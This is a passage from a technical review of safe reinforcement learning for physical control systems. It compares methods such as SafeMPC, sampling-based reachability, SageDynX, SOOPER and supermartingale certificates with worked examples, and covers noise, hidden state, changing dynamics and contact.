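The first term is the model's error bar at the centre. The second allows for the change in g between the centre and the edge of the set. The third allows for the curvature of h, where L_∇h is a Lipschitz constant of its gradient. The bounds on the components form a box. The algorithm encloses this box in an ellipsoid, then encloses the sum of the two ellipsoids in a single ellipsoid. Each enclosure adds states that the system cannot reach.

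Repeating this for T steps gives a sequence of ellipsoids. These would grow quickly under a fixed list of actions, so SafeMPC plans actions of the form u = k + K(x − p), which push the state back towards the ellipsoid's centre p. It optimises k but keeps K fixed, because Koller and colleagues found it hard to optimise both.

### Why the plans have to be short

The whole of the last ellipsoid has to fit into the safe set, so its growth limits how far ahead the agent can plan. In the one-variable example, where the prior model predicts 1.2x + u and g has a Lipschitz constant of 0.3, the ellipsoid is an interval of half-width r around p. If the error bar is 0.1 everywhere, then

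rₜ₊₁ = (|1.2 + K| + 0.3(1 + |K|)) rₜ + 0.1.

Suppose the safe set contains all states within 0.4 of zero. Without feedback (K = 0), the half-width is 0.1 after one step, 0.25 after two and 0.475 after three, so no plan can have more than two steps. With K = −0.7, it is 0.30 after three steps and 0.41 after four, when the interval is too wide for the safe set even if centred at zero. With K = −1.2, the half-width never exceeds 0.3 and the plan can be any length, but stronger feedback needs larger actions, which the motor may not be able to supply.

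These intervals are wider than necessary. With K = −0.7, the real state stays within 0.2 of the planned path, because g is never larger than 0.1. The method produces wider intervals because it uses the error bar only at the centre of the interval and allows g to change from there as fast as its Lipschitz constant permits.

The 2019 paper adds a second way to predict the next set, which also linearizes the learned model and accounts for how the error bar changes across the set. If the learned correction m is zero in the example, this method gives the correct limit of 0.2, and the horizon is no longer restricted. It requires Lipschitz constants for σ and for the gradient of m, but the designer can compute these because both functions are known.

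### Why a safe plan always remains

At every time step, SafeMPC searches for a plan whose ellipsoids contain only allowed states and whose last ellipsoid lies inside the safe set. If it finds one, it applies the plan's first action. If it doesn't, it continues with the rest of the previous plan and then switches to the backup policy.

The safety proof is by induction. The agent starts in the safe set, where it can use the backup policy. If it has a valid plan and carries out the first action, the real state is inside the plan's next ellipsoid, so the remaining actions still lead to the safe set without a violation. The backup policy can take over from there, so the agent has a safe way to continue whether or not it finds a new plan. New data do not invalidate an old plan, because the error bars from all model updates hold jointly with probability 1 − δ.

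So the agent stays safe even if the optimiser fails. This matters because the planning problem is non-convex, so the optimiser may miss a plan that exists. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will find another plan, and the agent may end up using only the backup policy. The proof also doesn't guarantee convergence to a target.

### Combining safety with a task

A plan for returning to safety can be much shorter than a plan for doing a task well. In an example from Koller and colleagues, a racing car can brake in less time than it takes to see how its line through a bend affects its later speed. SafeMPC therefore plans two trajectories with the same first action. The safety trajectory uses ellipsoids and returns to the safe set. The performance trajectory extends further ahead and uses an approximation that takes less computation, in which every predicted state has a normal distribution.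 If this approximation is poor, the agent may perform badly, but it remains safe.

A simpler arrangement is a safety filter, which lets any learning algorithm propose an action and changes it as little as possible to make it safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed one based on predictive control in 2018. Koller and colleagues object that a filter doesn't take the task into account. In their example, an agent at position 0 can move one step left, stay or move one step right. The best reward is at −1, which is unsafe, and the second best is at 1. The agent proposes to move left. Staying is the closest safe action, so the filter makes the agent stay at 0 forever, even though it could safely collect the reward at 1.

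Recovery-based shielding, a related method, lets the learner act freely as long as a model predicts that a given backup policy could recover from the next state. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. This takes less computation than searching for a return plan, but it forbids actions from which only a different policy could recover.

When the shield uses a Gaussian process, its guarantee depends on how it predicts several steps ahead. A Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for the next state only if the current state is known exactly. From the second step onward, the current state is uncertain, so the exact distribution has no convenient form. A common approximation uses a normal distribution at every step instead, which makes the calculated probability of a violation an estimate that may be too low. Koller and colleagues make the same objection to predictive controllers that use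 this approximation to limit the probability of a violation.

### Tests on a pendulum and a cart

Koller and colleagues first tested SafeMPC on exploration alone, using the simulated pendulum and a simplified prior model, as in the 2017 experiment. The agent began with 25 measurements from the safe set, then looked for the most informative ones from which it could plan a return. With a horizon of one step, it could go only one step outside the safe set and soon stopped learning much. A horizon of four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was so large at first that the agent became too cautious. Four steps also worked best when the agent had to explore in a single run of 200 steps without resets, though five steps did only slightly worse.

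These experiments test the planning method but not whether an engineer could supply the safe set. Koller and colleagues derived it from the true region of attraction of the backup policy, which nobody would know for a real machine. In the 2019 paper, they also designed the backup policy itself from the true dynamics, linearised at the target. Both papers also follow the 2017 experiment in using β = 2, which weakens the guarantee. (There is also an oddity in the constants. Both papers state that the pendulum falls beyond a certain angle because the motor is too weak, but they give a torque limit of 1 newton-metre, while gravity exerts at most 0.74. The limit may be in scaled units.)

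The 2019 paper adds a task in which a cart must move along a rail while balancing a pole, without letting the pole hit the floor. The cart starts at −2 and should stop at 2.6, and the rail ends at 3. The agent started with no data and learned over eight episodes of 50 steps. Koller and colleagues repeated this six times, giving 48 runs for each setting. They compared SafeMPC, with a two-step safety trajectory, to a cautious predictive controller that had the performance trajectory but no return plan.

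| Steps in performance trajectory | Failed runs without return plan | Failed runs with SafeMPC | Final cost without return plan | Final cost with SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0 | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0 | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0 | 153 | 163 |

Performance is averaged over successful runs. When planning 15 steps ahead, SafeMPC performed only about 7% worse than the other controller. With 5 or 10 steps, it avoided accidents but performed much worse than the other controller did in its successful runs. Planning further ahead did not by itself make the other controller safe. Koller and colleagues suggest that with 5 steps that controller detected the danger too late, while with 15 it often could not find a valid plan and had no fallback.

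48 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 6%, and neither can the 50 safe measurements in the 2017 experiment. But the difference from the 42 failures in the first row is far too large to be chance.

### Sampling whole functions instead of growing ellipsoids

The ellipsoids are also too large because they allow the model error to change arbitrarily from one step to the next, whereas the real error is a single fixed function. For example, a model that underestimates the mass of a pendulum does so at every step.

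*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* draws complete functions at random from the Gaussian process and simulates the system with each. For a given sequence of actions, each function produces one trajectory. The question is how many functions are enough to be confident that the real system behaves almost like one of them.

Suppose that a random function has probability at least p of lying within ε of the real g everywhere. If we draw N functions independently, the chance that none of them is this close is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. The paper proves that p is at least e^−(C + φ(ε)), which leads to the requirement

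N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^−(C + φ(ε))).

Here φ(ε) measures how rarely a random function from the prior Gaussian process stays within ε of zero, and it grows as ε shrinks. The constant C bounds the distance, in a norm, between the real g and the model's estimate. The proof uses δ/2 because C is valid only with probability 1 − δ/2.

For 99% confidence, we need about 780 functions if C + φ(ε) is 5, about 117,000 if it is 10, and 17 million if it is 15. We don't know which function is the close one, so the controller has to keep all the simulated trajectories safe, each with a growing margin around it for ε and for noise.

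Other sampling methods often assume that the real system is a random draw from the same distribution as the samples. This proof assumes only a limit B_g on the norm of g, but overstating that limit greatly increases the required number of functions. Before any data arrive, C is B_g²/2, so raising B_g from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about 160,000.

After each step, the controller also recalculates the predictions and discards any function whose predictions have changed by more than the close function's could. Discarding these functions makes it possible to prove that a new plan will exist at every later step, which SafeMPC does not guarantee. Under further assumptions, the system also converges to a neighbourhood of the target that gets smaller as ε and the noise decrease. The proof again uses a Lyapunov function, but only in a small region around the target, where it has to work for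 every sampled function.

In a simulated lane change, the new method predicted 51 steps, or about three seconds, from 45 data points. With enough samples, the predicted set stayed within the lane. The largest test of the new method used 20 million samples. The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues were extremely large after 14 steps and too large to compute beyond that.

Seventy functions were enough to control a pendulum with 99.9% confidence. This implies that each function had roughly a one in ten chance of being within the tolerance of 0.002. However, the paper estimates the probability behind φ(ε) by simulation and designs the region around the target from 100 sampled functions, so the 99.9% is not fully proven. The method was also too slow for real-time use, since one planning step took about 105 milliseconds and the pendulum needed a new action every 15 milliseconds.

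### Learning enough, and knowing when to stop

SafeMPC doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything, and the sampling method relies on data collected before the run starts. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that an agent can stay safe while learning enough to perform almost optimally, in a single run without resets. This removes an important limitation of the 2017 method, whose theorem guaranteed exploration only if the agent could measure any safe state at will.

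The method considers all dynamics functions that lie within every error bar so far. A pessimistic plan respects the constraints and ends in the safe set for all of these functions, while an optimistic plan must do so for only one of them. If the error bars are valid, every pessimistic plan is safe on the real system, and every plan that is safe on the real system is optimistic.

To explore, the agent carries out a pessimistic plan that would pass through a very uncertain state under at least one plausible function. The real system may never reach that state, but the agent learns something either way. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, it passes near the uncertain state. If it doesn't, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent has taken measurements there.

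We can make this precise for a system without noise. Suppose the uncertainty is at most ε_c everywhere on the real path. With a Lipschitz constant L for the closed loop, the real and predicted paths then differ by at most ε_c(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) after H steps. If the uncertainty changes by at most L_w per unit of distance, the agent should aim for a state where it is at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w ε_c (1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

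With ε_c = 0.01, L = 1.1, L_w = 0.2 and ten steps, ε_d is about 0.042. So if the agent aims for an uncertainty of 0.042, it is sure to take at least one measurement where the uncertainty is 0.01 or more.

The model becomes accurate enough after finitely many such measurements, so exploration ends. By then the agent knows how to carry out every plan that is safe with a small margin and is linked to the plans known at the start by a continuous series of safe plans. If a car can take a jump safely either very slowly or very fast but not at any speed in between, an agent that starts out knowing only the slow jump will never discover the fast one.

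An agent with only one task does not need to explore everything. Prajapat and colleagues therefore give their algorithm, SageDynX, a stopping rule that compares two rewards. The optimistic reward is the highest that any optimistic plan could earn under any plausible dynamics function. The pessimistic reward is a lower bound on what the best pessimistic plan would earn on the real system. It equals the model's predicted reward minus an allowance for the model's uncertainty along the plan. The agent stops exploring when the difference between the two rewards is at most Kε, where ε is the designer's tolerance and K is a constant.

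For example, if the optimistic reward is 100, the pessimistic reward is 96 and the permitted difference is 5, the agent can stop exploring. Its plan will earn at least 96, and no plan it could have discovered would earn more than 100. It may still know very little about states that no good plan visits.

Until then, the agent keeps looking for informative measurements, preferably near the path of the optimistic plan. After each measurement, it makes a new plan from its current state. It must be able to return to the safe set, but it doesn't have to do so before replanning.

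The proof assumes more about the safe set than SafeMPC does. The agent must be able to steer every plausible system from any state in the set to any other. The result on rewards also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics there to within ε_c. "Almost optimal" refers to plans of a fixed length that end in the safe set, and noise limits how small the tolerance can be. In practice, SageDynX checks a finite sample of functions instead of all plausible ones and considers only simple feedback policies. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on car racing and on drone navigation with aerodynamic effects, and report that it quickly approached optimal performance without compromising safety.

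### Keeping to a cost budget

All the methods so far define safety by the states that the system may visit. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER algorithm instead limits the expected total cost of an episode to a budget d. It starts with a prior policy that is cautious but not very good at the task. This policy may come from a simulator or old data, and it plays the same role as the backup policy in SafeMPC.

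The agent plans optimistically in its learned model, with an extra reward for visiting uncertain states. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in this episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum exceeds the budget, the prior policy takes over.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If a bold action followed by the prior policy is estimated to add a cost of at most 5, the agent may take the action. If the estimate is 7, the agent may not take it, even if the actual added cost would have been 3. As the model improves, the estimate gets closer to the actual cost and the agent can take more of these actions.

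Without noise, the safety argument is much the same as for SafeMPC. The prior policy can complete the episode within the budget from the initial state. The agent permits an action only if it has checked that the prior policy can still do so from the resulting state. If a check fails, the prior policy can therefore take over and finish the episode within the budget. The argument relies on the pessimistic estimates never being too low, which requires well-calibrated error bars, and on a prior policy that is within budget for every plausible system.

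In general, SOOPER guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. Wendl and colleagues also prove a regret bound, which implies that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best safe policy tends to zero. They tested SOOPER on simulated benchmarks and real hardware, and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises such methods because their pessimistic estimates can make the agent too cautious and their results can depend on the size of the extra reward for exploration. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws functions from a Gaussian process, as in the car and pendulum tests above, and looks for a policy that stays within a slightly reduced budget under every function drawn. Instead of adding a reward for exploration, it requires each episode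 to provide a minimum amount of information. If the policy with the highest expected reward already meets this minimum, the agent uses it.

The number of functions the proof requires grows very quickly with the number of state variables, because the probability that a random function is close to the real one in every component is the product of the probabilities for each component. With a norm limit of 1, φ = 3 for each component and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 5,000 functions for two state variables, 5.5 million for four and 6 billion for six. Vignola and colleagues call this a conservative worst-case bound and say far fewer are enough in practice. They also use ensembles of neural networks for larger problems and test the approach on a real robot. With fewer functions than the bound requires, or with an ensemble, the proof no longer applies and the evidence for safety is experimental.

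### What each guarantee allows

The table shows what each method guarantees when its assumptions hold. Every method needs valid error bars or a known bound on the norm, so the table lists only the other main requirements.

| Method | What it proves | What else it needs | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov certificate (2017) | Convergence to the target from every state in the certified set | Lyapunov function, Lipschitz constants, initial safe policy | Simulated pendulum |
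| SafeMPC | No constraint violation at any time | Safe set with backup policy, Lipschitz constants | Simulated pendulum and cart with pole |
| Sampled dynamics with predictive control | No constraint violation at any time, and convergence to a neighbourhood of the target | Bounded noise, region near the target that is safe for all samples | Simulated car (prediction only) and pendulum |
| SageDynX | No constraint violation at any time, and almost optimal reward after finite time | Bounded noise, safe set in which the agent can steer freely | Car racing and drone navigation |
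| SOOPER | Expected cost within budget in every episode, and average shortfall tending to zero | Prior policy within budget for every plausible system | Simulated benchmarks and hardware |
| SBSRL | Expected cost within budget in every episode, and almost optimal reward after finitely many episodes | Policy within budget, with a margin, for every plausible system | Simulated benchmarks and hardware |

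The methods in this table with hardware tests are the ones that limit only expected cost. Such a limit can permit a run that a stability guarantee would forbid. For example, suppose the prior model of the earlier one-variable system is exactly right, so the next state is 1.2x + u. Each episode starts at a random state between −1 and 1 and lasts 100 steps. Each step with the state more than 4 from zero adds 1 to the cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5.

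Suppose a policy applies u = −0.7x when x is at most 0.99 and no control when x is larger. In 99.5% of episodes, the state halves at every step and the cost is zero. In the other 0.5%, the state grows by 20% per step, passes 4 after eight steps and ends up about 80 million from the target. Each of these episodes has a cost of 92, but they are rare enough that the expected cost is 0.46, which is within budget. No stability certificate could cover the starting states above 0.99, because the state does not converge from there.

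Koller and colleagues object that limits on expected cost allow arbitrarily large and frequent violations. Violations can be large, as in this example, but their maximum frequency depends on the cost assigned to them and the budget. If hitting the sheet of glass has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, at most 1% of episodes can contain a hit. A designer can therefore make violations rare by assigning them a high cost. But the limit applies to each episode separately. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one violation in 300 independent episodes is about 95%, whereas a SafeMPC guarantee with δ = 0.01 limits the chance of any violation over the machine's whole operating life to 1%.

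## Noise, hidden state and changing dynamics

A guarantee for a machine's whole operating life holds only while the machine behaves as the theorem assumes. The 2017 theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues assumes that the current state and action exactly determine the next state, that the controller knows the current state, and that the dynamics never change. It allows noise only in the measurements the agent learns from. A real pendulum can violate these assumptions because draughts push the rod, the angle sensor may not report the velocity, the bearings wear out, and someone may hang a heavier weight on the end.

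### Disturbances with a known limit

Suppose the closed loop in the one-variable example is xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + wₜ, where the disturbance w can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. Then

|xₜ| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 0.2.

The first term decays to zero, but the second does not. As before, a constant w of 0.1 makes the state settle at 0.2, and if w keeps changing, the state never settles. The state no longer converges to the target, but it is still ultimately bounded, meaning that every trajectory from a given region comes within some distance b of the target in finite time and stays there. Here, b can be any distance above 0.2.

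Input-to-state stability is a stronger property that covers disturbances of every size at once. If W is the largest disturbance, it requires

|xₜ| ≤ p(|x₀|, t) + q(W),

where p shrinks to zero over time and q grows with W from q(0) = 0. In the example, p is 0.5ᵗ|x₀| and q is 2W, so halving the disturbance halves the remaining error. A pendulum with a weak motor has this property only for small W, because a strong enough gust tips it over.

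The grid check needs one more term for the disturbance. If W is the most that a disturbance can move the next state, then v at the next state is at most v(μ) + L_v(βσ + W). On a very fine grid with the original error bar of 0.1 + 0.2x², a disturbance of up to W = 0.1 shrinks the certified range from 0.22–2.28 to 0.5–2.0, and the state ends up within about 0.5 of the target. More data narrows the error bar but does not reduce W. With the better error bar of 0.02 + 0.05x², the same disturbance moves the inner edge of the range from 0.04 to 0.25, and even a perfect model could not bring it below 0.2.

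Model error that remains at the target acts as a disturbance. *Stable Model-based Control with Gaussian Process Regression for Robot Manipulators* (2018) uses a Gaussian process to correct an engineer's model of a robot arm. The paper guarantees that the tracking error stays bounded around zero, but proves convergence only as the number of training points tends to infinity.

### Noise without a limit

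Scampicchio and colleagues note that assuming bounded noise can be restrictive, and that designing for the worst case can make a controller too cautious. A common alternative is normally distributed noise, which has no largest value, so no region is safe forever. Vinogradska, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Stability of Controllers for Gaussian Process Forward Models*, point out that under such noise every trajectory eventually leaves any ball around the target with probability 1.

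Even a tiny risk per step adds up. If a machine has a one in a million chance of leaving its safe region at each step and takes 100 steps per second, the chance that it leaves is about 30% within an hour and over 99.9% within a day. A guarantee therefore has to include a time horizon, a probability or both.

Vinogradska's group uses finite-time stability, which specifies a set of starting states, a larger set the system should stay in, a probability and a time limit. As printed, the definition bounds the probability that the system is outside the larger set at each time separately, not the probability that it ever leaves that set within the time limit.

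The 2016 paper, an early stability analysis for Gaussian process models, considers two kinds of dynamics. In the first, the next state is the model's prediction μ, so the system is deterministic, and the method finds a ball of states that converge to the target. In the second, the next state is a random draw from the model's normal distribution, and the method uses numerical integration to find starting states that reach the goal by the deadline with a required probability. Both cases differ from the one in the 2017 theorem. The first leaves out the model's error, and the second treats it as fresh noise at every step, although the real error is one fixed function.

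A longer version, *Stability of Controllers for Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Vinogradska, Bischoff and colleagues, 2017), shows that with random draws the state often has the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. For the loop 0.5x + w, where w is normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, this distribution is normal with standard deviation 0.115. The state is then more than 0.5 from the target about once in 67,000 steps. But having a long-run distribution does not make a system safe. A pendulum that almost never gets back up after a fall has one too, even though it spends nearly all its time down.

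### Lyapunov functions that fall on average

With random noise, v may rise at some steps even if the policy is good. A supermartingale certificate only requires v to fall, or at least not rise, on average:

E[v(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ] ≤ v(xₜ).

If this holds throughout a level set V(c) and v is never negative, the probability of ever leaving V(c) is at most v(x₀)/c. If each run stops as soon as v reaches c, the average final value of v cannot exceed v(x₀). That average is also at least pc, where p is the fraction of runs in which v reaches c, so p is at most v(x₀)/c. A system that starts where v is a tenth of c therefore has at least a 90% chance of staying in the set forever.

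This does not contradict the claim that every trajectory eventually escapes, because the condition can hold at the target only if there is no noise there. At the target, v is already zero and cannot fall further. Noise that grows from zero with the distance from the target meets this requirement, but a draught that pushes a pendulum even when it is upright does not.

When noise persists at the target, we can still bound the risk over a fixed time. If v rises by at most m per step on average, the probability of leaving V(c) within T steps is at most (v(x₀) + mT)/c. Suppose the loop with normal noise starts at the target and |x| must stay below 2. With v = x², m = 0.01 and c = 4, so the bound is 25% after 100 steps and reaches 100% after 400. With v = exp(25x²), the same formula gives less than 1 in 10³⁸ for an hour at 100 steps per second. This function equals 1 at the target instead of 0,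 but the bound still holds. The bound from x² is much weaker because x² grows too slowly to reflect how rare large deviations are. The tiny figure relies on the noise being exactly normal. If someone bumps into the machine once a month, the risk from that is far larger than the calculated one.

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) avoids the difficulty at the target by using a target set instead of a point. The function v must fall by at least ε per step on average everywhere outside the set, and no disturbance may take the system out of the set. From a starting state x₀, the system then reaches the set with probability 1, in at most v(x₀)/ε steps on average.

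Suppose each step takes the state x to 0.5x + w, where w is drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target set is |x| ≤ 0.2. While the state is outside the set, v = |x| falls by at least 0.1 per step on average. This guarantees that a state starting at x = 2 reaches the set within 20 steps on average, though the actual average is about four. A worst-case analysis could not prove that the state enters the set, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 would keep it just outside.

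The proof uses a grid check with the same margin L_Δv τ as the 2017 theorem. Unlike that theorem, it also needs the average of v over the noise at each grid point, and for a neural network there is no formula for this average. Lechner and colleagues split the range of the noise into cells and bound v from above in each, which gives a proven upper limit on the average. They certified neural network policies for a two-variable linear system with limited input and for an inverted pendulum with noise in both state variables. The certified regions were small, with the absolute values of the two variables adding up to at most 0.5 at the start and 0.2 in the target set.

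Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, study the p-region of attraction, the set of states from which a system converges to the target with probability at least p. They work in continuous time with noise that vanishes at the target. If the Lyapunov function v falls on average throughout a level set V(c₂), then from a starting state x₀ in the set, the probability of converging without leaving it is at least 1 − v(x₀)/c₂.

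A neural network may fit well over a large region but fail this condition near the target. Su and colleagues therefore use a neural function W farther out and a quadratic v close in. If W falls on average until the state enters V(c₁), and v takes over from there, the probability of convergence is at least

(1 − W(x₀)/β₂)(1 − c₁/c₂),

where β₂ is the value of W at the edge of the larger region. For example, if W(x₀) is a fifth of β₂ and c₁ is a tenth of c₂, the bound is 72%.

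Su and colleagues tested their method on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator with random disturbances proportional to its state variables. They trained W on simulations and on an equation whose exact solution identifies all states with some chance of converging, then verified it with dReal. The verified region was larger than those from a quadratic function and from sum-of-squares programming. They also started 10,000 simulations from a state outside the region of attraction of the noise-free system. More than 10% converged, so noise can make the system converge from a state where it otherwise would not. This does little for safety, since nearly 90% of the runs may still have failed to converge.

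Both methods assume known dynamics and a known noise distribution. With a learned model, we have to add L_v βσ to the average of v at the next state, and also count the risk that the model's error bars are wrong. If the error bars fail with probability 1% and the certificate allows a 10% chance of leaving the safe set, the total risk is at most their sum, 11%.

### One observation with two possible successors

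Suppose the action in the one-variable example takes effect one step late, so that xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ₋₁. At x = 1, the next state is 0.5 if the previous action was −0.7, but 1.2 if it was zero. A model that uses only x and the current action has the same input in both cases, so any prediction it makes is wrong by at least 0.35 in one of them. No error bar smaller than 0.35 can therefore be valid. More data make the error bars less reliable, because they reduce σ without reducing the spread of outcomes.

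A pendulum with only an angle sensor has the same problem. At 5 degrees it may be swinging outward or back, and its next angle depends on which. Predicting that angle also requires the velocity, just as predicting the delayed system's next state requires the previous action.

The usual remedy is to include recent measurements and actions in the state. For the delayed system, the pair (xₜ, uₜ₋₁) is enough. For the pendulum, two successive angles give a rough estimate of the velocity. If each angle can be off by 0.1 degrees and the measurements are 0.01 seconds apart, the estimate can be off by 20 degrees per second.

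We can treat such an estimation error as a disturbance. If the controller in the original example receives x + e instead of x, with e between −0.1 and 0.1, the policy u = −0.7(x + e) makes the next state 0.5x − 0.7e. The state then ends up within 0.14 of the target. A system with an imperfect sensor can therefore still be stable, as long as the estimation error has a known limit and the policy does not magnify it too much.

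The grid check takes far more computation when the state includes a long history. Five past angles and five past actions make ten state variables, so a grid with τ = 0.01 needs about 10³⁰ points by the earlier formula.

*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) studies robot arms whose friction depends on past motion through an internal state that no sensor measures. The paper argues, under explicit regularity assumptions, that a controller using only current measurements cannot reduce its tracking error below a certain minimum. This minimum grows with the variance of the hidden state and vanishes once the controller uses a history longer than the friction's memory.

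Their own controller sets the gains of a conventional controller using attention, a neural network component that weighs different moments in the recent history. On a simulated two-joint arm, it reduced tracking error by 12 percentage points more than a deeper attention network when the friction's memory was short, and by 19 points more when the memory matched the length of the history. When the memory was long, the advantage disappeared, and four of ten training runs diverged or produced a policy that did not account for the arm's load. Recurrent networks, which compress the history into a running summary, did worse than the smallest network without history. The controller therefore needs access to the past on this task, but training may not produce a policy that uses it well.

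Cirrincione and Fagiolini acknowledge that they give up the convergence guarantees of classical adaptive control. A Lyapunov constraint on the gains only partly restores these guarantees.

### When the machine changes

Learning from old data is dangerous if the machine has changed since. Suppose a new load changes the one-variable system from 1.2x + u to 1.8x + u. Under u = −0.7x, the state used to halve at every step but now grows by 10%. At x = 1, an agent with 100 old measurements of 0.5 and ten new ones of 1.1 would estimate the next state at about 0.55. Because σ does not depend on the measured values, the ten contradictory measurements slightly reduce the model's estimated uncertainty.

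The method makes this worse by intersecting each new interval for v with all earlier ones, so an outdated upper bound continues to apply. An empty intersection is at least a clear sign that some assumption has failed.

One remedy is to forget old measurements, either by discarding them or by giving them less weight. The best amount of forgetting depends on how fast the machine changes. Suppose each measurement has noise of standard deviation 0.01 and the true value drifts by 0.001 per step. If the agent averages the last 100 measurements at one state, the noise mostly cancels, but the average lags the true value by about 0.05. With the last five, the lag is 0.002 and the remaining noise is about 0.0045. Forgetting also removes information about rarely visited states, so the error bars there widen again and the certified region shrinks unless the agent keeps going back to measure its edge.

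Forgetting alone provides no guarantee, because nothing limits how much the machine has changed since the last measurement. A bound on the rate of change does. If the model error g at any state and action changes by at most r per step, we can add an age term to the Lipschitz inequality from earlier. A measurement yᵢ taken k steps ago at zᵢ then implies

|g(z) − yᵢ| ≤ E + L_g‖z − zᵢ‖ + rk.

Slow wear adds little to the error bar. If wear shifts the next state by at most 0.1 over 1,000 hours at a steady rate, a day-old measurement adds only 0.0024. With faster drift, such as r = 0.0001 per step at 100 steps per second, a ten-second-old measurement adds 0.1, and the agent would have to remeasure the whole level set continually. A new load changes the dynamics in a single step, so no small r covers it.

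Change detection is better suited to sudden changes. Without noise, it can detect one in a single step. In the example with the new load, the better error bar at x = 1 allows a next state of at most 0.57, so a measurement of 1.1 proves that the model is wrong.

With noise, a single rise in v doesn't show that the certificate is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a monitor that bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it at each step on v falling by less than the certificate requires. As long as the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make money on average, and by Ville's inequality, the general form of the v(x₀)/c bound, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20 units, the chance of it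 ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In one of their examples, a robot climbs toward a target and slips backwards with probability ¼ at each step. A slip gives a score of ¾ and a forward step a score of −¼. If the monitor stakes half its money each time, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875, so the expected multiplier is exactly 1. If the chance of slipping rises to ½, the money typically grows by about 10% per step and reaches 20 units after about 32 steps.

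Smaller changes take much longer to detect. The table gives the number of alarms in 50 runs. Where at least half the runs raised an alarm, it also gives the median delay, measured in observations. One monitor weighted past observations equally, and the other gave more weight to those from nearby states.

| Change | Equal weights | More weight to nearby states |
|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
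| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear system, control 5% weaker | 19 | 16 |
| Linear system, control 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the certificate failed only in some regions, so the violations were lost in the average computed by the monitor with equal weights. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that a persistent violation will eventually trigger an alarm with high probability, but halving the size of the violation roughly quadruples the number of observations their bound requires.

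At 100 steps per second, 2,241 observations take 22 seconds, and a pendulum whose closed loop has become unstable could fall long before that. The monitor also tests only the states the machine visits, so if the machine stays near the target, the monitor may miss a failure of the certificate near the edge of the level set. An alarm is useful only if there is a safe way to respond. Falling back on the initial policy may not help. In the example with the new load, that policy is u = −0.7x, the same one that has become unstable. A policy with a gain of 1.2 would still reduce the state by 40% per step, which is another reason to design the initial policy for a wide range of dynamics.

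### Contact and impact

If the pendulum bounces off the sheet of glass at 15 degrees with half its speed, its dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant. When it is moving outward at 1 radian per second and hits the glass just before the end of a time step, its velocity at the end of the step is −0.5. If it starts 0.001 radians farther back, it may not reach the glass in that step, and its velocity is still about 1. The next states differ by about 1.5 although the current ones differ by only 0.001, and we can make the starting difference as small as we like without closing that gap.

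The grid check then fails because a grid point on one side of this boundary gives no information about a state on the other side. The Gaussian process has a similar problem because, with a smooth kernel, it extrapolates from free motion across the boundary. Modelling the glass as a very stiff spring makes the constant finite but too large to be useful. With L_f = 1,500 and L_v = L_π = 1, keeping the grid margin below 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.00003. By the earlier formula, checking a system with four state variables at a billion points per second would then take thousands of years.

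Dry friction is usually a milder problem. The jump in force violates the assumption of continuity for a model that predicts acceleration, but the velocity does not jump, so the next state after a short time step usually depends continuously on the current one.

Lyapunov's theorem does not strictly need continuous dynamics. The earlier proof used continuity only to show that v falls by at least some fixed amount at each step while it stays above a given positive level. If we require such a fall directly, for example of at least 1% at every step, the proof also works for discontinuous systems. For systems with known dynamics that alternate between smooth motion and sudden jumps, a standard stability result requires v to fall during the smooth motion and not to rise at the jumps. The pendulum's energy-like function meets the second condition because hitting the glass halves the speed and leaves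 the angle unchanged.

We could learn a separate model, with its own Lipschitz constant, for each side of the boundary, and require states near the boundary to pass the check for both possible outcomes. This works if an engineer knows roughly where contact occurs and how it changes the dynamics. An agent that hasn't been told about the glass cannot detect it from measurements of free motion, however many it has.
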